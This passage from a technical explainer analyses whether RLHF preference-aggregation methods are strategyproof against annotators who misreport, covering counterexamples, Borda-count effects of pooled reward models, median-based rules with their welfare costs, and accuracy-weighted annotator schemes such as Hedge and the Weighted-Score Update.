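Proposition 3.3 states that two existing methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the policy with the highest average reward across annotators, using cautious estimates. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off annotator. The proof gives a counterexample for each method, assuming enough data for perfect estimates.

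The first counterexample has two annotators, two features and two responses. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. A balanced response scores 1/2 on both, and a dry response scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. Annotator 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and annotator 2 only about warmth, with weights (0, 1).

| Reward | Balanced response | Dry response |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
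| Annotator 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are truthful | 1 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 1, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When both annotators answer truthfully, the policy gives the balanced response and each annotator receives a reward of 1/2. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike warmth, the policy gives the dry response, which raises annotator 1's reward to 3/4 and lowers annotator 2's to 0.

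The misreport would be hard to spot in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotator 1 would choose the dry response over the balanced one in 56 per cent of comparisons when answering truthfully, and in 68 per cent when using the false weights. As in the five-annotator example, the annotator exaggerates a real preference rather than reversing it.

The same false weights also work against MaxMin-RLHF when annotator 2's true weights are (1/2, 1/2). Annotator 1 pretends to be the person whom the balanced response serves worst, and if the policy must always give the same response, the method switches to the dry response to help them. A policy that could randomise would give the dry response 4/7 of the time, and annotator 1 would receive 0.64, still more than 1/2.

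### Exaggerating a feature nobody cares about

Proposition 3.4 shows that, under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic annotator can reduce welfare almost to zero even when a policy with close to maximum welfare was available. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this "arbitrarily large misalignment" in their abstract.

The proof uses three features. Suppose that they are accuracy, mentions of a product, and bullet points, and that nobody's weights can exceed a total length of 1. Annotator 1 wants only product mentions and has true weights (0, 1, 0). The other four care about accuracy, but only weakly, with weights (1/4, 0, 0). The policy can give one of two responses:

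- an accurate one, with features (0.990, 0, 0)
- a promotional one, with features (0, 0.1, 0.995)

If everyone is truthful, the accurate response has a total reward of 0.990 and the promotional one has 0.1, so the policy picks the accurate response and annotator 1 receives nothing. If annotator 1 instead reports weights of (0, 0, 1), as though they cared only about bullet points, the promotional response appears to be worth 0.995, slightly more than the accurate one. The policy switches to it, annotator 1 receives 0.1, and the others receive nothing.

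Annotator 1 lies about bullet points because the promotional response contains so many of them. The largest permitted weight on bullet points adds 0.995 to the response's total, while the same weight on product mentions would add only 0.1 because the response has few of them. The other annotators have no view on bullet points, so their reports don't offset the false one. Annotator 1 doesn't care about bullet points either, so this annotator is no worse off if the policy produces more of them.

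The misreport works because a comparison records which response won but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which every annotator is truthful. If a model's better responses happen to mention "AI" often, annotators choose them for their quality, and training also rewards the keyword.

### Why this is a worst case

The counterexample needs a very particular set of preferences. The four truthful annotators each give accuracy a weight of 1/4, so their combined weight is 1, the most that one annotator can give to anything. If each gave it a weight of 1, the accurate response would have a total reward of 3.96, and no single report could overturn it.

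The misreport also works only if the policy has a limited set of responses to choose from. Suppose the policy could give an accurate response with bullet points, with features (0.7, 0, 0.7). The misreport would raise that response's apparent total to 1.4, above the promotional response's 0.995. The policy would then choose it, and annotator 1 would get bullet points but no product mentions. A real language model can combine features in many ways, so a misreport about an irrelevant feature may not produce the response the annotator wants.

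The paper defines social welfare as an average, but its proof adds the rewards up. Using averages, welfare in the example falls from 0.198 to 0.02, the same proportional loss as with sums but a smaller absolute one. If B is the maximum length of a weight vector and L the maximum length of a feature vector, one false report can change the apparent total reward of any response by at most 2BL. With perfect estimates, it can therefore lower the average welfare of k annotators by at most 4BL/k. In a large group, one annotator can remove most of the available welfare only if that welfare was small to begin with.

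Both propositions prove that a harmful case exists, but they don't establish how often such cases occur. The examples also leave out the KL penalty, which would make the policy shift gradually rather than switch completely. The same paper proves a limit on every strategyproof method, but these two propositions concern only existing methods.

A method that estimates each person's rewards separately can be easier to manipulate than one that pools the comparisons. In the five-annotator example, suppose the developer estimates five separate reward gaps and averages them. If the fifth annotator reports A 99 per cent of the time, their estimated gap is 4.6, while each of the others' is −0.41. The average is 0.59, and the policy gives A 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent under pooling. Capping individual rewards reduces the fifth annotator's influence but also ignores part of any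 truthful preference that exceeds the cap.

### Pooled training as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the average probability that it beats another response to the same prompt. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

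The proof follows from the condition for maximum likelihood. For each response y, the wins that the reward model predicts must add up to the wins that annotators report:

sum over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = sum over y′ of P(y beats y′)

The left side increases with r(y). A response with more reported wins must therefore get a higher reward.

The paper includes an example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z. The table restates it for a group of ten annotators.

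| Annotators | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 | X, Y, Z |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Z, Y, X |

If all ten annotators answer truthfully, X beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average is 0.60. Y beats X 40 per cent of the time and Z 90 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.65. Y therefore gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers X to either alternative.

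The six annotators who favour X can change this result without changing any report about X. If two of them say they prefer Z to Y, Y beats Z only 70 per cent of the time. Y's average win rate falls to 0.55, and X comes first. Both annotators then get a response worth 10 to them instead of 3. If only one of them did this, X and Y would tie.

This tactic, known as burying, becomes more powerful when there are more responses. If one annotator in ten moves a rival from second place to last, the rival's average falls by 0.05 with three responses and by 0.086 with eight.

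In this example, the misreport also raises the average value of the chosen response from 2.8 to 6. The six annotators care far more about getting X than the other four care about avoiding it, and burying Y lets them express how strongly they feel. But annotators with weak preferences can use the same tactic, and the developer can't tell from the reports which annotators have strong preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this. In their model, one extra vote changes a response's probability slightly and proportionally, so voting for a less preferred response never helps. In the Borda example, the policy selects the response with the highest reward, so a small shift can change the winner. Training with β = 0.1 is closer to the Borda example.

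The evidence for strategic behaviour here comes from voting theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that voters can gain by misreporting under the Borda count, and they apply it to annotators. In their simulation, the learned rewards closely matched the Borda count and differed from the average utility. This result confirms how pooling combines reports, but the simulation included no strategic annotators. Other experiments have examined profitable misreporting in paid fine-tuning, where money changes the incentives.

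*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes from the Borda result that a developer has to treat data collection as an incentive problem. That includes choosing which pairs to compare. The theorem assumes uniformly random pairs, so a developer who selects pairs by margin or uncertainty changes how much each report counts.

### How a misreport carries over between rounds

The propositions and the Borda theorem describe training on a single dataset, so they prove nothing about repeated rounds. We can still apply the standard formulas to a simple case. Suppose the fifth annotator reports 1 in the first round and is truthful from then on, and every round has the same number of comparisons between A and B. The table gives the probability that the policy chooses A.

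| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference policy, all comparisons pooled | 69% | 40% | 31% | 25% |
| Reset, latest comparisons only | 69% | 31% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Reset, all comparisons pooled | 69% | 60% | 40% | 7% |

With a fixed reference policy, the figure would have stayed at 17 per cent if the reports in every round had been truthful. New reports dilute the old misreport but never remove it, and after five rounds it still adds about eight percentage points.

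If the developer uses resets and trains only on the latest comparisons, the misreport permanently multiplies the odds of A by 11. This soon matters little, because each truthful round multiplies the same odds by 0.2. If the developer combines resets with pooling, the old misreport affects the estimated reward in every later round, and A stays ahead for a second round after the fifth annotator has become truthful.

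For Llama 3, Meta kept old comparisons when training the reward model but mostly dropped them when training the policy. With this approach, an early misreport would soon leave the policy's own training data, but it could still influence the policy if the developer used the reward model to select responses.

Early reports also affect which comparisons annotators see later. Suppose the fifth annotator misreports in each of five rounds and the developer resets the reference policy every time. The policy then gives A 98 per cent of the time. If the developer samples two responses independently, only about one pair in 28 contains both A and B. The other four annotators could correct the policy only through those pairs, so correction would take longer than the table suggests. Developers can reduce the problem by sampling from different versions of the model or pairing responses that differ.

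*Alignment Tampering* identifies the underlying weakness that the model's own outputs make up the comparisons that later train it. The paper is about a model's influence on its training data, not an annotator's, but we can infer that an annotator who shifts the policy in one round also changes what everyone judges in the next.

Annotators who return every round could also plan ahead. Someone might report against their own preference now, accepting a slightly worse policy, so that later rounds contain comparisons they are more likely to win. They could also learn from each new policy how the other annotators are answering, which the fifth annotator would need to know to judge whether the group is close to evenly split. Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition of strategyproofness covers only the policy trained on one dataset. A method could satisfy it in every round and still let someone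 gain in later rounds by misreporting early.

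## Can a rule for combining answers make honesty the best choice?

An aggregation rule can make truthful reporting the best choice for every annotator only when the preferences or the available policies have a suitable structure, and such a rule usually reduces social welfare somewhat. In the five-annotator example, one exaggerated report pushed the mean past one half, but the median is 0.4 with or without the exaggeration.

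Such rules work without payments or any later check on who was right. They suit annotators who care about the policy that training produces.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median

Suppose three annotators each say how often the policy should give a short answer rather than a long one, and their ideals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An annotator's preferences are single-peaked if they have one ideal point and, of two results on the same side of it, always prefer the nearer one. The table shows what the annotator with the ideal of 0.9 can achieve.

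| Highest annotator's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (truthful) | 0.533 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.433 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.3 |

Under the mean, the highest annotator can bring the result closer to 0.9 by reporting 1. If the scale had no upper limit, a report of 2 would bring it to exactly 0.9. Under the median, every report above 0.5 has the same effect, and a report below 0.5 moves the result further from 0.9. The same holds in reverse for the lowest annotator, and the middle annotator already gets their ideal result. Nobody can gain by misreporting, so the median is strategyproof here.

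Wojtowicz and colleagues explain strategyproofness in terms of menus, an idea they take from earlier work on voting. A rule is strategyproof if it gives each annotator their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other annotators' reports. When the others report 0.2 and 0.5, the highest annotator's menu under the median runs from 0.2 to 0.5, and reporting truthfully gets them 0.5, their favourite item on it. Under the mean, the menu runs from 0.233 to 0.567, but reporting truthfully gets them 0.533 when they would prefer 0.567.

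Hervé Moulin described the whole family of such rules in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). The developer includes some fixed numbers alongside the annotators' reports and takes the median of them all. If the reports are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, including 0.4 twice moves the median from 0.5 to 0.4. The fixed numbers pull the result towards a default, and annotators cannot change them. For single-peaked preferences, these generalised medians are the only strategyproof rules that treat all annotators alike and use only their ideal points.

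### What the median costs

The mean minimises the total squared distance from the annotators' ideals, so the median does worse by that measure. In the three-annotator example the difference is tiny, with a total of 0.250 for the median and 0.247 for the mean. If 51 annotators have an ideal of 0 and 49 have an ideal of 1, the median is 0 and its total is 49, about twice the mean's total of 25, and the ratio can never be more than two.

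*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to predictions based on several features. Each person reports one number and wants the model's prediction for them to be close to the truth. The best strategyproof rule without randomness can have up to d + 1 times the squared error of ordinary least squares, where d is the number of adjustable coefficients. With 16 coefficients, randomisation reduces this worst-case factor from 17 to 1.89 if people want to minimise their expected absolute error, but doesn't reduce it if they want to minimise their expected squared error.

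These people each care about a single prediction, whereas annotators care about a whole policy, so the factors don't carry over directly. But Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that people respond to the rule in use. In a 2015 laboratory study, participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof rule. Store managers at the clothing chain Zara often inflated their shipment requests when popular items were scarce.

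### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The median no longer guarantees that honesty is the best choice when preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose the annotator with an ideal of 0.9 dislikes an unpredictable mixture of short and long answers, and so prefers 0.2 to 0.5. Reporting 0.9 truthfully gives a median of 0.5, but reporting 0.2 gives a median of 0.2, which this annotator prefers.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no replacement for the median avoids this problem in general. Their theorem covers rules that involve no chance, can produce at least three outcomes, and must work however voters rank those outcomes. Under any such rule, either one fixed voter always gets their favourite, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

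A majority vote between two outcomes avoids the theorem, because voting for the outcome you like less can never help you. Single-peaked preferences also avoid it, because they exclude many rankings. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, presents such restrictions on preferences as one of the main ways around the impossibility results.

### How the theorem limits preference learning

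Language models can give far more than two responses, and annotators may rank them in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to turn the voting theorem into a limit on training methods. Their argument has three steps:

1. Treat each response as a candidate in an election. Give it a feature of its own, so that annotators can value every response separately.
2. Give each annotator a reward of 1 for their favourite response, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost nothing for the rest.
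3. Elect whichever response the trained policy would give. If the training method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.

The theorem now leaves only two kinds of method, both of which can give very bad results: one annotator always decides, or the policy only ever gives one of two fixed responses.

Take five annotators and four responses, with second choices worth 0.99 and third choices worth 0.01. Suppose annotator 1 always decides.

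| Response | Annotator 1 | Each of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.794 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The policy outputs A, with an average reward of 0.2, although B would have given almost everyone the maximum. Annotator 1 would have lost only 0.01 from a switch to B. As the value of a second choice approaches 1, the loss of social welfare approaches 4/5.

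Now suppose the policy can give only A or B, and the annotators choose between them by majority vote. No annotator has a reason to misreport. But if all five rank C first, D second and A third, the policy gives A and the average reward is 0.01 instead of 1.

Theorem 3.5 generalises these examples. For every strategyproof method with k annotators, there are preferences for which its expected social welfare falls short of the best possible by at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where the best is about 1. By Corollary 3.6, the method achieves at most 1/k of the best social welfare in the worst case, which is 20 per cent with five annotators and 1 per cent with 100. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce this loss, because it arises even when the developer knows every reported preference exactly.

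Randomisation doesn't help either. A later version of the voting theorem shows that any strategyproof rule involving chance is a lottery over rules that each follow a single voter or choose between two fixed outcomes. Suppose that five annotators each have a different favourite but share a second choice, which could be any of 400 responses. Each fixed pair contains only two responses, so at least one of the 400 has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of being in a pair that the lottery draws. If that response is the shared second choice, the lottery nearly always picks one annotator's favourite, which gives an average reward of about 0.2, whereas the second choice would have given everyone 0.99.

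### How bad is it in practice?

The 1/k limit is a worst case, and a simple method called random dictatorship reaches it. The developer picks an annotator at random and trains the policy on that person's preferences alone. That annotator gets at least as much reward as they would from the policy with the highest social welfare. If no reward is negative, the others get at least zero, so on average the method achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare.

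Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a harsher result for random dictatorship by measuring welfare against a coin toss between two responses. Suppose nine people gain 0.1 each from a short answer and a tenth gains 2 from a long one. The total reward is 0.9 for the short answer and 2 for the long one, so a coin toss averages 1.45. Random dictatorship picks the short answer nine times out of ten and averages only 1.01. When welfare is measured as the gain over a coin toss, the method's worst-case performance has no lower limit as a share of the best possible gain.

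They then looked for such losses in four collections of real human choices, about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language model responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. In all four, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. People mostly disagreed about how much things mattered in the kidney and food decisions. In the trolley and language model data, they often disagreed about which option was better, and some of the language model annotators were worse off than under a coin toss.

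This is encouraging, although the calculation treats the recorded choices as truthful and the fitted preferences as correct. It suggests that the preferences in the proof of Theorem 3.5, where everybody shares a second choice almost as good as their favourite, may be rare. But many people probably have such preferences about language models. For example, five people might each favour a different tone and all be nearly as happy with a neutral one, which random dictatorship would never choose.

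### Deciding one feature at a time

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by restricting the set of policies. As in their earlier examples, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that the average features a policy can achieve form a hyperrectangle (a box in any number of dimensions), so the developer can set each average anywhere in its range without affecting the others.

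Under this condition, the best policy is easy to find because it depends only on the sign of each feature's combined weight. If the combined weight on warmth is positive, the policy should be as warm as possible, and if it is negative, as cold as possible. The median weight is positive when most annotators' weights are positive, so the coordinate-wise median (the median taken separately for each feature) is equivalent to a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who wants more warmth can't gain by claiming to want less, and exaggerating has no effect on the result.

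The construction behind Theorem 3.5 violates the condition. In that construction, each response has its own feature, so the average value of a feature is the probability of giving that response. These probabilities must add up to one, so raising one means lowering others.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Developers observe comparisons, not weights, so Kleine Buening and colleagues combine the median with the kind of pessimism described earlier for fixed datasets. MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate. The algorithm has five steps:

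1. For each annotator, estimate the weights that make that person's reports most probable.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the reports. Its size shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per annotator.
3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks to get a set of possible medians.
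4. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any of these medians would give it.
5. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

For example, a policy might be able to set a single feature, warmth, anywhere from −1 to 1. The estimated weights for three annotators are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. If each estimate has a margin of error of 0.1, the true median could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. It must be positive, so the policy sets warmth to 1. If the margin is 0.3, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, and the policy sets warmth to 0 because any other setting might do harm.

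Pessimism gives the middle annotator a reason to exaggerate. Suppose their true weight is 0.2 and the margin is 0.3. A truthful report leaves warmth at 0 and gains them nothing. If they answer as someone with a weight of 0.8 would, the lowest possible median rises to 0.5, the policy sets warmth to 1, and they gain 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, they would gain nothing by exaggerating. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof, and the incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the estimates improve.

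Kleine Buening and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 limits the gain from misreporting. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i can gain no more than a constant times

κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The factor κᵢ measures how well the annotator's comparisons cover the features of every possible policy. It has no finite value if, for example, the two options in every pair they judged were equally warm. This guarantee requires coverage of all policies because a misreport could lead the method to any of them, whereas guarantees for honest data usually require coverage only of the best policy.

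With 16 features, √(d/n) is 0.4 for 100 comparisons, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000. The constant includes 1/γ, a factor of at least 4 from the earlier guarantees. The theorem therefore rules out very little when annotators answer only a few hundred questions each.

### How much welfare the method loses

Theorem 4.2 limits the loss of social welfare when everyone is truthful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with κ* for the worst coverage of the best policy in any annotator's data, the limit is

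√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n)

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second is the loss from uncertain estimates, and it grows with k because the proof adds up all the annotators' estimation errors. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same limit holds when annotators follow any strategy that is best whatever the others do. Such strategies may exaggerate weights but never reverse their signs.

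Suppose the weights and the average features both have length at most 1, so social welfare can't exceed 1. With 16 features and 100 annotators, the first term is √(16/100) = 0.4. The full expression contains a logarithm that raises it to about 1.1 at 95 per cent confidence. A limit above 1 guarantees nothing, although actual losses could be far smaller.

Even with perfect coverage (κ* = 1), the second term is harder to reduce. To bring it down to 0.4 as well, each of the 100 annotators would have to judge a million pairs, or 100 million in total. Dividing Llama 2's 1.4 million new comparisons among about 20 people, with 70,000 pairs each, would minimize the sum of the two terms, but the sum would still be 1.2.

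The second term grows with k even if all annotators have identical preferences. Standard training would pool their reports, so each additional person would make the estimate more precise. The median method loses this advantage because it estimates each annotator's preferences separately to stop one person from dominating.

### When the median and the mean disagree

The first term also depends on preferences being spread evenly around their mean. Its proof uses the median of the annotators' weights as an estimate of the mean, which fails if preferences are skewed. Suppose a policy can set brevity, warmth and formality anywhere from −1 to 1, and three annotators have the following weights.

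| | Brevity | Warmth | Formality | Reward with all at 1 | Reward with all at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Mean | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | | |

The median method sets every feature to 1, and all three annotators would prefer the exact opposite. The result is the same with 300 annotators, 100 of each type. For skewed preferences like these, the loss doesn't shrink as the number of annotators grows, contrary to what one might expect from the first term. *Aggregation* states the general problem that voting on issues separately can produce an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available outcome.

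Skewed weights are plausible in annotation. For example, most people may slightly prefer an answer with a joke, while a few find the joke deeply offensive. The median does not reflect how strongly those few object, for the same reason that exaggeration does not change it.

The example also shows that the method protects only against annotators who act alone. Annotators 1 and 2 could trade votes, with annotator 1 pretending to oppose warmth and annotator 2 pretending to oppose formality. The policy would then set brevity to 1 and the other two features to −1. Annotators 1 and 2 would each get a reward of 3 instead of −1, and annotator 3 would get −5. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' rule for regression also protects against groups, because each person in that setting cares about only one prediction.

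### When features affect one another

Developers can't always set a language model's features independently. In Stanford's example, a very helpful response necessarily carries some risk of harm, so they can't decide on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Detail and brevity conflict in a similar way.

Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy can also violate the box condition, because moving further on one feature leaves less room to move on another. Suppose the policy can move a total distance of 1 in any direction, and the method moves it in the direction of the median weights.

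| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true weights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Median if all are truthful | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Median if annotator 1 reports 0.2 for warmth | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Annotator 1 cares twice as much about detail as about warmth. When everyone is truthful, the policy adds more warmth than detail. Annotator 1 can get exactly the balance they want by understating their interest in warmth, which raises their reward from 1.02 to 1.12. The estimates here are perfect, so more data wouldn't remove the incentive to misreport.

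### Non-linear rewards and repeated rounds

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards to future work. Wojtowicz and colleagues handle them by adding features. If people like warmth only in short answers, the developer can add a feature for the product of warmth and brevity. This makes the reward linear again, but it violates the box condition, since a policy whose answers are all as warm and as brief as possible can't have a low value for the product. The added features also increase d. Adding the products of all pairs to 16 features brings the total to 136, and the first welfare term for 100 annotators rises from 0.4 to 1.2.

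Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box condition by holding a vote on each choice between two responses rather than on each feature. Their voting-by-issues rules are strategyproof as long as an extra vote for a response never makes the policy less likely to give it. The developer must know, at least approximately, which questions users will ask. If training also changes the model's internal features, the guarantee holds only approximately.

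Both papers assume that annotators report once. No known result extends the median method's guarantee to annotators who care about the policy and report in every round, and extending it may be difficult. κᵢ depends on the pairs annotators judge and not on their answers, so they can't influence it in a fixed dataset, but in iterative learning their answers shape the next round's pairs. If they help push warmth to its maximum, few later pairs will differ in warmth, and κᵢ will be large for the new data, so they could gain more by misreporting.

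Repeated rounds also make vote trading easier. If annotators 1 and 2 promise to trade votes only once, each does better by breaking the promise and voting truthfully. But if they meet every week and can see how the policy has changed, each can punish a broken promise in the next round.

Hao and Duan do model repeated rounds, but their annotators want influence over the combined answer or higher pay, not a particular policy.

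## Can later outcomes be used to reward honest annotators?

Later outcomes can make honesty the best choice for annotators who want to keep their influence, if the developer eventually learns which response in each pair was right. The developer compares every report with the outcome and gives accurate annotators more influence in the next round. Hao and Duan's two papers apply this idea to iterative preference learning. The method works much better for questions of fact, such as whether a road is congested, than for questions of taste.

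### How the weights change

Hao and Duan (2024) add a third stage to the usual round. The process runs for T rounds, and each of the N annotators starts with a weight of 1.

1. The policy writes a pair of responses to each prompt, and each annotator reports a probability that the first response is better.
2. The developer takes the weighted mean of the reports on each pair and trains the policy on the results with DPO.
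3. The developer learns which response in each pair was better, records 1 for the first or 0 for the second, and updates every annotator's weight.

DPO normally takes a winner and a loser, and the papers don't explain how to use a probability in its loss. One way would be to train on both orders of the pair, weighted by the mean report.

The update in stage 3 is

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error)

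The mean squared error is the average of (report − outcome)² over the round's prompts, and α is a small step size. With five annotators and 52 weekly rounds, the recommended α is 0.166. An annotator who reports 0.6 on a single pair then keeps 97 per cent of their weight if the first response turns out better, and 94 per cent if the second does. All weights shrink over time, but the weighted mean depends only on their ratios.

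Each annotator wants the largest possible total weight, added up over all rounds, as a measure of influence or pay.

### Why honesty loses the least weight

Suppose an annotator believes that response A is better with probability 0.6.

| Report for A | Squared error if A is better | Squared error if B is better | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
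| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The honest report has the lowest expected error. The same is true for any belief q and report r, because

q × (1 − r)² + (1 − q) × r² = (r − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The term q × (1 − q) depends only on how unsure the annotator is, and (r − q)² is zero only for an honest report, so an honest report has the lowest expected squared error. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The new weight decreases linearly with the squared error, so an honest report also gives the annotator the highest expected weight.

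Some rewards for accuracy are not proper scoring rules. Hao and Duan describe a developer who assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to reports within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. An annotator with a belief of 0.6 then expects a weight of 0.3 from an honest report and 0.6 from a report of 0.8.

After several rounds, an annotator's weight is the product of one factor from each round. Honesty is best in every round if the annotator thinks that the outcomes are independent and that the current report won't affect later questions. The second condition is doubtful in iterative learning, because reports shape the policy that generates the next pairs. An honest annotator expects an error of 0.25 on a pair whose responses are equally likely to win, and 0.09 on a pair in which one response has a 90 per cent chance of winning. An annotator who plans ahead could therefore gain by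 steering the policy towards pairs with a predictable winner.

### Why Hedge rewards exaggeration

Hedge, a standard method for learning which advisers to trust, uses an exponential update instead:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × squared error)

The learning rate η plays the same role as α. The two updates are almost identical for small errors, but the exponential curve flattens as the error grows. With η = 1, an error of 0.64 leaves an annotator with 53 per cent of their weight, whereas the linear update would leave 36 per cent. Because Hedge penalises large errors less than the linear update does, annotators can gain by giving answers that reduce their error when they are right but increase it when they are wrong.

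The next table shows the effect on an annotator who believes that A is better with probability 0.8.

| Report for A | Expected weight under Hedge (η = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | 0.874 |
| 0.85 | 0.879 |
| 0.90 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.874 |

Hao and Duan prove that Hedge gives every annotator a reason to exaggerate unless their belief is 0, 0.5 or 1. But the incentive is tiny at the learning rates developers would use over many rounds. With η = 0.166, this annotator's best report is 0.816, which raises their expected weight by only 0.004 per cent.

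### Annotators who want a share of the total weight

Hao and Duan's update comes from earlier research on forecasting. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied experts who predict yes-or-no events and want as much weight as possible. They proved that a method that multiplies each weight by a factor is truthful exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule. One of their examples is the quadratic update above, with a single question per round.

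Whether experts do best by reporting honestly depends on how the developer measures error. If the weights depend on the absolute error, |report − outcome|, an expert who believes that an event has a 49 per cent chance does best by reporting 0. With the quadratic update, which uses squared error, experts can't raise their combined weight even by coordinating their reports, because each expert's weight depends only on their own accuracy.

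However, an annotator's influence depends on their share of the total weight. If everyone's weight doubles, nobody gains influence. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection and shows that under the quadratic update, honesty is no longer experts' best strategy when they want a larger share.

Suppose five annotators have equal weights. One thinks A and B are equally likely to be better, and the other four are certain that B is better. If A turns out better, the four lose a lot of weight, so whatever weight the first annotator has kept is a larger share of the total. The first annotator can therefore increase their expected share by overstating the probability that A is better. With α = 0.5, reporting 0.58 instead of 0.50 raises that share from 24.2 to 24.3 per cent. With α = 0.166, the best report is 0.53.

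Freeman and colleagues' remedy, the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), compares each expert with the group:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − average error))

The average weights each expert's error by their share, so the shares always add up to one. In effect, the experts bet part of their influence on being more accurate than the group. An expert's new share falls linearly with their own error, so honesty is again the best choice. In the example with η = 0.5, the first annotator expects a share of 22.0 per cent from reporting 0.50 and 21.9 per cent from reporting 0.58.

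WSU is truthful only for experts who look no further than the next round. An expert's share two rounds ahead doesn't fall in a straight line with today's error, because today's result also changes the average that applies in the next round. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved this problem with a lottery. For every past round, the mechanism picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + error/4. It then follows the expert with the fewest points, and redraws the whole lottery after each round. An honest report minimises the chance of a point, so it maximises the chance of selection in every later round. The proof assumes that each expert regards the outcomes and the other experts' reports as independent from one round to the next, which may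 not hold for annotators who see one another's influence on the policy.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Honest reports are useful only if the weights then favour the right people. Hao and Duan measure this by regret, here the developer's total squared error beyond that of the best single annotator in hindsight. They prove that it is at most

3√(T ln N / 2)

The proof follows the combined weight of all the annotators, W, which starts at N.

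1. At the end, W is at least as large as the best annotator's own weight. If L is that person's total error, the logarithm of W is therefore at least −αL − α²T.
2. In each round, W shrinks by a factor of 1 − α × (weighted average error). If M is the sum of these averages over all rounds, the logarithm of W is at most ln N − αM + α²T/8.
3. Together, these limits give M − L ≤ (ln N)/α + 9αT/8. Setting α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal and produces the bound.
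4. The squared error of a weighted mean is never greater than the weighted mean of the squared errors, so the developer's total error is at most M.

The term α²T/8 in step 2 is unnecessary. Removing it and making α slightly larger improves the bound to 2√(T ln N), which Freeman and colleagues prove for WSU.

The bound grows with the square root of T, so the regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds increases. With weekly rounds, getting close to zero would take a very long time. The table is for five annotators.

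| Rounds | Time at one round a week | Most regret per round that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 year | 0.37 |
| 116 | 2.2 years | 0.25 |
| 724 | 14 years | 0.10 |
| 2,897 | 56 years | 0.05 |

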